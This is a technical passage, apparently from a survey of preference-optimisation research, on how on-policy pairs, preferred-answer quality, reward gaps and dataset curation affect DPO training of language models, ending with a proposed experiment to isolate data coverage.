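A pair of answers is *on-policy* if the model being trained wrote both in roughly its current state, and *off-policy* otherwise. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared the two using the squared loss of IPO. An 11-billion-parameter preference model, used in place of human labellers, relabelled four datasets covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and chat. Offline policies trained on these pairs directly. Online policies generated new pairs as they trained, and a smaller preference model chose the better answer in each. This smaller model was itself trained on the relabelled data, so online training had no extra information about the labellers' preferences. At the same divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally had higher win rates, and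 their best results were higher on all four tasks.

To test whether coverage explained the gap between online and offline training, the researchers saved every pair that an online run generated, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order would reproduce the online run. Shuffling does not change $\Sigma$ or any other measure of coverage, because these are averages over pairs. But the shuffled data gave little improvement over the ordinary offline data, except on the chat task, where it came close to online training. Performance dropped only when the pairs were heavily shuffled. The order of the pairs therefore also mattered, and coverage can't explain the whole gap for this loss and these models.

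Two further results are more favourable to the coverage hypothesis. As the policies grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, the gap between shuffled and online data narrowed on two of three tasks. When the researchers replaced the IPO loss with one that imitates the winner of each pair, training on the shuffled data worked about as well as online training. Tang and colleagues count this second result as support for the hypothesis, but the imitation loss ignores the losing answer once the winner is known, so the result shows the value of having good answers to copy rather than of measuring differences.

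They also built offline datasets from different pairs of models.

| Sources of the two answers | Result of offline training |
| --- | --- |
| Starting model twice (approximately the original data) | among the best |
| Starting model and online policy after 800 steps | among the best |
| Online policies after 800 and 4,000 steps | worse |
| Online policy after 4,000 steps, twice | only slightly better than the starting model |

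The last row is surprising, because those answers were much better than anything the offline policies learned to produce. Tang and colleagues conclude that at least one answer should come from the starting model. Coverage relative to a reference may explain why. Comparing strong answers with each other doesn't measure how they differ from the starting model's answers. Comparing the 800-step policy with the starting model measures that difference directly, which keeps the coefficient at or below 1. But by this explanation, the second row should also beat the first, and neither was consistently better.

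#### Later confirmations

Kim and colleagues tested their theory of on-policy DPO, described earlier, on the summarisation dataset TL;DR with Pythia 1.4B. They trained one model for five rounds, with new pairs from its current version each round, and another for five passes through the first round's pairs. Over five runs, the on-policy model kept improving, while the other levelled off early and got worse after its first pass.

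They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on chat prompts. AlpacaEval 2.0 compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, and the model's length-controlled win rate on it rose from 32.0% before training to 41.3% after three off-policy passes. With on-policy training, the win rate was 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after the three rounds, so it exceeded the off-policy result only from the second round. The off-policy model scored higher on the question-answering tests TruthfulQA and ARC.

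Better coverage would explain these results, but in the summarisation test the on-policy model also saw five times as many distinct labelled pairs. A test that isolated coverage would give the off-policy model the same number of pairs, all drawn from the starting model.

*CroCo* (2026), a study of multilingual models, compared training a model on pairs of its own answers with training it on pairs from another model. EuroLLM-9B beat the baseline in 10 of 14 settings when trained on its own answers. When it was trained on answers from aya-3B, the gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero or slightly negative. The aya-3B pairs had improved aya-3B itself in 11 of 14 settings, so *CroCo* attributes the weaker results to the origin of the pairs, not their quality. Quality could still matter, because answers good enough to improve a 3-billion-parameter model may do little to improve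 one three times its size.

#### Exceptions

On-policy pairs are not always better. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models for two rounds each, with either on-policy pairs or answers from the UltraFeedback dataset. The same preference model labelled both kinds. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Training pairs | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 |
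| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Off-policy | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| On-policy | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |

Llama-3 always gained more from its own answers. Zephyr gained more from other models' answers at first, and later from its own. Phi-2 hardly improved with either. Sun, Li and colleagues propose that models need diverse pairs early in training and high-quality ones later.

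Coverage could explain the same pattern. A weak model rarely writes good answers, so its own pairs contain little evidence about how good answers differ from its usual ones. The theory from Kim and colleagues similarly requires the first batch to be large enough to include good answers. Zephyr's average answer length was 824 at the start, 1,278 after on-policy training and 1,903 after off-policy training, so the UltraFeedback pairs may have covered longer answers that Zephyr seldom wrote. The experiment did not compare the feature differences in the two sets of pairs.

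Work since 2024 has therefore confirmed the advantage of on-policy pairs for models that already write good answers, but not for weaker ones.

### The quality of the preferred answer

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, varied the chosen and rejected answers separately. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had received only supervised fine-tuning, and collected five answers to each prompt. They scored the answers with a reward model and used the scores to build pairs for DPO. Before DPO, the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 12.7%. The table gives averages over three runs.

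| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Open Assistant 2 prompts | UltraFeedback prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| best | worst | 20.9% | 36.5% |
| best | low | 19.2% | 34.5% |
| best | medium | 19.3% | 34.2% |
| best | high | 19.6% | 33.6% |
| high | worst | 17.4% | 30.9% |
| medium | worst | 17.0% | 26.7% |
| low | worst | 15.2% | 25.8% |

On UltraFeedback, changing the rejected answer moved the win rate by at most 2.9 points, while changing the preferred answer moved it by up to 10.7 points. This result is consistent with explanations based on either answer quality or coverage. Coverage guarantees state that the learned policy will match a comparator policy that the data covers, and data with better preferred answers covers a better comparator.

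Pan and colleagues explain the asymmetry with a formula. Suppose the preferred answers come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones, independently, from $\pi_l$. Given that $a$ and $b$ form a pair, the odds that $a$ is the preferred one are $\pi_w(a)\pi_l(b)$ to $\pi_w(b)\pi_l(a)$. DPO fits these odds with utility $\log[\pi_w(a)/\pi_l(a)]$, so it converges to

$$\pi(a\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{anc}}(a\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(a\mid x)}{\pi_l(a\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

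For example, suppose a good, a middling and a poor answer make up 80%, 15% and 5% of the preferred answers, and 10%, 30% and 60% of the rejected ones. With a uniform anchor and $\beta=1$, the resulting policy gives the good answer 93% of the time. If the middling and poor answers swap their shares of the rejected answers, this rises only to 95%.

They also prove that DPO can't raise the probability of a good answer that is missing from the data. The proof assumes that updating on the answers in the data leaves the probabilities of all other answers unchanged, which is false for a neural network. In the three-answer example from Song and colleagues, shared features correctly raise the probability of an answer that is missing from the data.

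A further test suggests that comparisons contributed little to these gains. The researchers trained one model with DPO, using the best answers as the preferred ones and drawing the rejected answers from the model itself during training. They trained another model only to imitate the preferred answers. On UltraFeedback prompts, the win rate was 37.6% with DPO and 35.8% with imitation. On Open Assistant 2 prompts, it was 19.0% with DPO and 18.7% with imitation. Imitation therefore accounts for most of the improvement over 12.7%. It needs no coverage of differences during training, but a person or, as here, a reward model must first identify the answers worth copying.

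Using some of the model's own answers as rejected ones did raise the win rate. With good preferred answers, it rose from 34.5% to 39.4% when 10% of the data was on-policy and to 39.2% when 20% was. With poor preferred answers, it rose only from 25.8% to 27.7% at the 10% share and 27.4% at the 20% share. Coverage could explain why a small share was enough, because a pair of a good answer and one of the model's own measures the difference between a good comparator and the starting model. Training against the model's own likely mistakes could also explain it.

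### Large gaps or small ones

Pan and colleagues cite four earlier studies that disagree about how large the gap between the preferred and rejected answers should be. Two, by Khaki and colleagues and by Gou and Nguyen, favour large gaps, and two, by Pattnaik and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues, favour moderate gaps. A large gap often comes with a better preferred answer, so Pan and colleagues separated the size of the gap from the quality of the preferred answer.

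| Held fixed | Change | Effect on win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gap of about 3.5 | average score of preferred answer from −5.15 to −2.98 | +8.7 points |
| Gap of about 1.4 | average score of preferred answer from −6.59 to −3.56 | +7.1 points |
| Preferred answers scoring −2.98 | gap from 1.92 to 3.54 | +1.4 points |
| Preferred answers scoring −3.56 | gap from 1.34 to 4.51 | +0.8 points |

Much of the apparent benefit of large gaps in other studies may therefore come from the higher quality of the preferred answers. This does not explain why some studies found that moderate gaps work best.

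Under the Bradley–Terry model, label noise and saturation together can produce such a result. Suppose utility depends on one feature with weight 1, so a pair with feature difference $z$ also has utility gap $z$. One label then provides $z^2\sigma'(z)$ of information about the weight. As the gap grows, $z^2$ increases, but $\sigma'(z)$ shrinks because the labels become more predictable.

| Gap | Worse answer wins | Information, relative to the best gap |
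| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 38% | 13% |
| 1 | 27% | 45% |
| 2.4 | 8% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 64% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 20% |

A study that widened gaps from 0.5 to 2 would find that larger gaps help, while one that widened them from 3 to 6 would find that they hurt. We can't check whether this explains why published results conflict, because different reward models score answers on different scales. This explanation also can't account for the small effects that Pan and colleagues found, since their reward model always preferred the higher-scoring answer and so made no random errors.

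Coverage suggests another reason for the conflict. Two answers can have a small reward gap because they are nearly identical, or because they are very different but equally good. Nearly identical answers have a feature difference close to zero, so their label is close to a coin toss and provides almost no information about any weight. A short, direct answer and a long, careful one that labellers like equally well have a large feature difference, so their label helps show how labellers trade brevity against care. A filter on reward gaps treats both kinds of pair alike. Whether small gaps look harmful in a study may therefore depend on how many of its pairs are near-copies.

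### Curating public datasets

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) examined five public preference datasets: TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and Code-Preference-Pairs. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct labelled every prompt by task, difficulty and quality, using an annotation method called Magpie. A separate reward model scored both answers in each pair. In every dataset except Code-Preference-Pairs, the preferred answer scored higher in only 70–80% of pairs.

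Djuhera and colleagues treat the other pairs as possibly mislabelled. Noise alone could explain this level of agreement, and also the 70% agreement between reward models and labellers mentioned earlier.

HelpSteer's score differences were concentrated near zero, which the researchers attribute to near-identical answers. Training on HelpSteer raised a Llama-3.1 8B model's average over 14 benchmarks only from 50.1 to 50.4, while training on TuluDPO raised it to 54.0. Poor coverage is a plausible cause, but HelpSteer is also much smaller than TuluDPO and has more low-quality prompts.

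Training on the narrow code dataset raised the same model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 57.9 to 70.7, but lowered its score on ARC from 55.0 to 45.1. Code comparisons may contain little information about which answers are better on other tasks, yet training on them can still change the model's answers to those tasks. But a Qwen-2.5 7B model trained on the same pairs did not lose accuracy on ARC, so the drop does not depend on the dataset alone.

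The researchers then built a new dataset, UltraMix, from the five datasets. They kept pairs with a good prompt that was not very easy and a preferred answer that scored higher than the rejected one. The preferred answer's score also had to be above the 25th percentile of its dataset, or the 80th for code. After they removed duplicates, 170,000 pairs were left. They later added 17,000 on mathematics and code, and then 3,000 on information seeking and reasoning, for which they accepted prompts of average quality. The final dataset is 30% smaller than TuluDPO.

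| Dataset | Llama-3.1 8B average | Qwen-2.5 7B average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No preference training | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| UltraMix, 170,000 pairs | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| UltraMix, 187,000 pairs | 55.4 | 61.6 |
| UltraMix, 190,000 pairs | 56.0 | 62.1 |

Across eight models, the final version beat TuluDPO by 1.1 to 2.5 points. For Llama, filtering by quality added only 0.2 points, while the 20,000 pairs chosen to fill gaps in the range of tasks added 1.9. The last 3,000 of those pairs, some with weaker prompts, contributed 0.7 of the 1.9 points. This is stronger evidence for covering the right prompts than for covering the right differences between answers, because nobody measured how the filters or the additions changed the feature differences within each task.

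### Rival explanations

Random label noise does not seem to explain the advantage of on-policy pairs. Kim and colleagues also removed this noise by training models on win probabilities computed from a reward model instead of win-or-lose labels. On-policy training still had the higher win rate, at 44.0% compared with 36.5%. Systematic errors in the reward model would remain with either type of label.

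Optimisation is a more serious alternative explanation, since shuffling alone lowered performance in the experiments by Tang and colleagues. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, argues that DPO learns little from a preferred answer that the anchor would almost never give, because the gradient vanishes. The gradient does not vanish at the start, when the trained policy equals the anchor and the implicit gap is 0. But suppose the anchor gives the preferred answer probability $10^{-30}$ and training raises this to $10^{-10}$, while the rejected answer's probability stays the same. With $\beta=0.1$, the implicit gap is then 4.6, and the factor that scales the gradient has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01. Further training on this pair changes the policy little, although the model will still practically never give the preferred answer. Off-policy pairs could fail for this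 reason even if they covered every relevant difference.

A good dataset can also score poorly because of the loss used to train on it. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, prove under mild assumptions that a DPO-style loss that improves the policy on prompts where the reference policy is poor must worsen it on prompts where the reference policy was already optimal. The average score on a benchmark therefore depends on how many prompts of each kind the benchmark contains.

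Answer quality is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because most ways of improving coverage also change the answers. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that both the range of answers in the data and the frequency of good ones affect what DPO learns.

#### An experiment that would separate them

Researchers could separate coverage from these rivals by keeping the same answers and changing only how they are paired. Suppose answers have scores for accuracy and clarity, labellers give each a weight of 1, and the log uses four answers:

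| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $w_1$ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| $w_2$ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| $l_1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $l_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first log compares $w_1$ with $l_1$ and $w_2$ with $l_2$, equally often. The second compares $w_1$ with $l_2$ and $w_2$ with $l_1$. Every gap is 1 in both logs, so the noise and saturation are the same, and so are the expected frequencies of the preferred and rejected answers. Imitating the preferred answers would give the same policy in both cases, apart from chance. But the difference covariances are

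$$\Sigma_1 = \frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_2 = \frac12\begin{pmatrix}5&-4\\-4&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

To estimate how much more labellers value accuracy than clarity, we need the direction $(1,-1)$. Its squared coefficient is 4 in the first log and 0.44 in the second. With 1,000 labels from each log, the standard errors are about 0.14 and 0.05 respectively, so we would need nine times as many labels from the first log to get the same precision.

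To test the effect of coverage properly, researchers could generate many answers per prompt and search for two pairings with matching scores and gaps but different coverage coefficients for the policy they want to match. They should first fit a linear reward model on frozen features, where the likelihood has a single peak and the order of the data does not matter. If the predicted difference in precision appears in the linear model but not after DPO, optimisation is hiding the effect of coverage. If it does not appear in the linear model, the features or the Bradley–Terry model are probably wrong. If DPO also does better with the better-covered pairing, and the advantage shrinks as both logs grow, neither answer quality nor gap size can explain the advantage.
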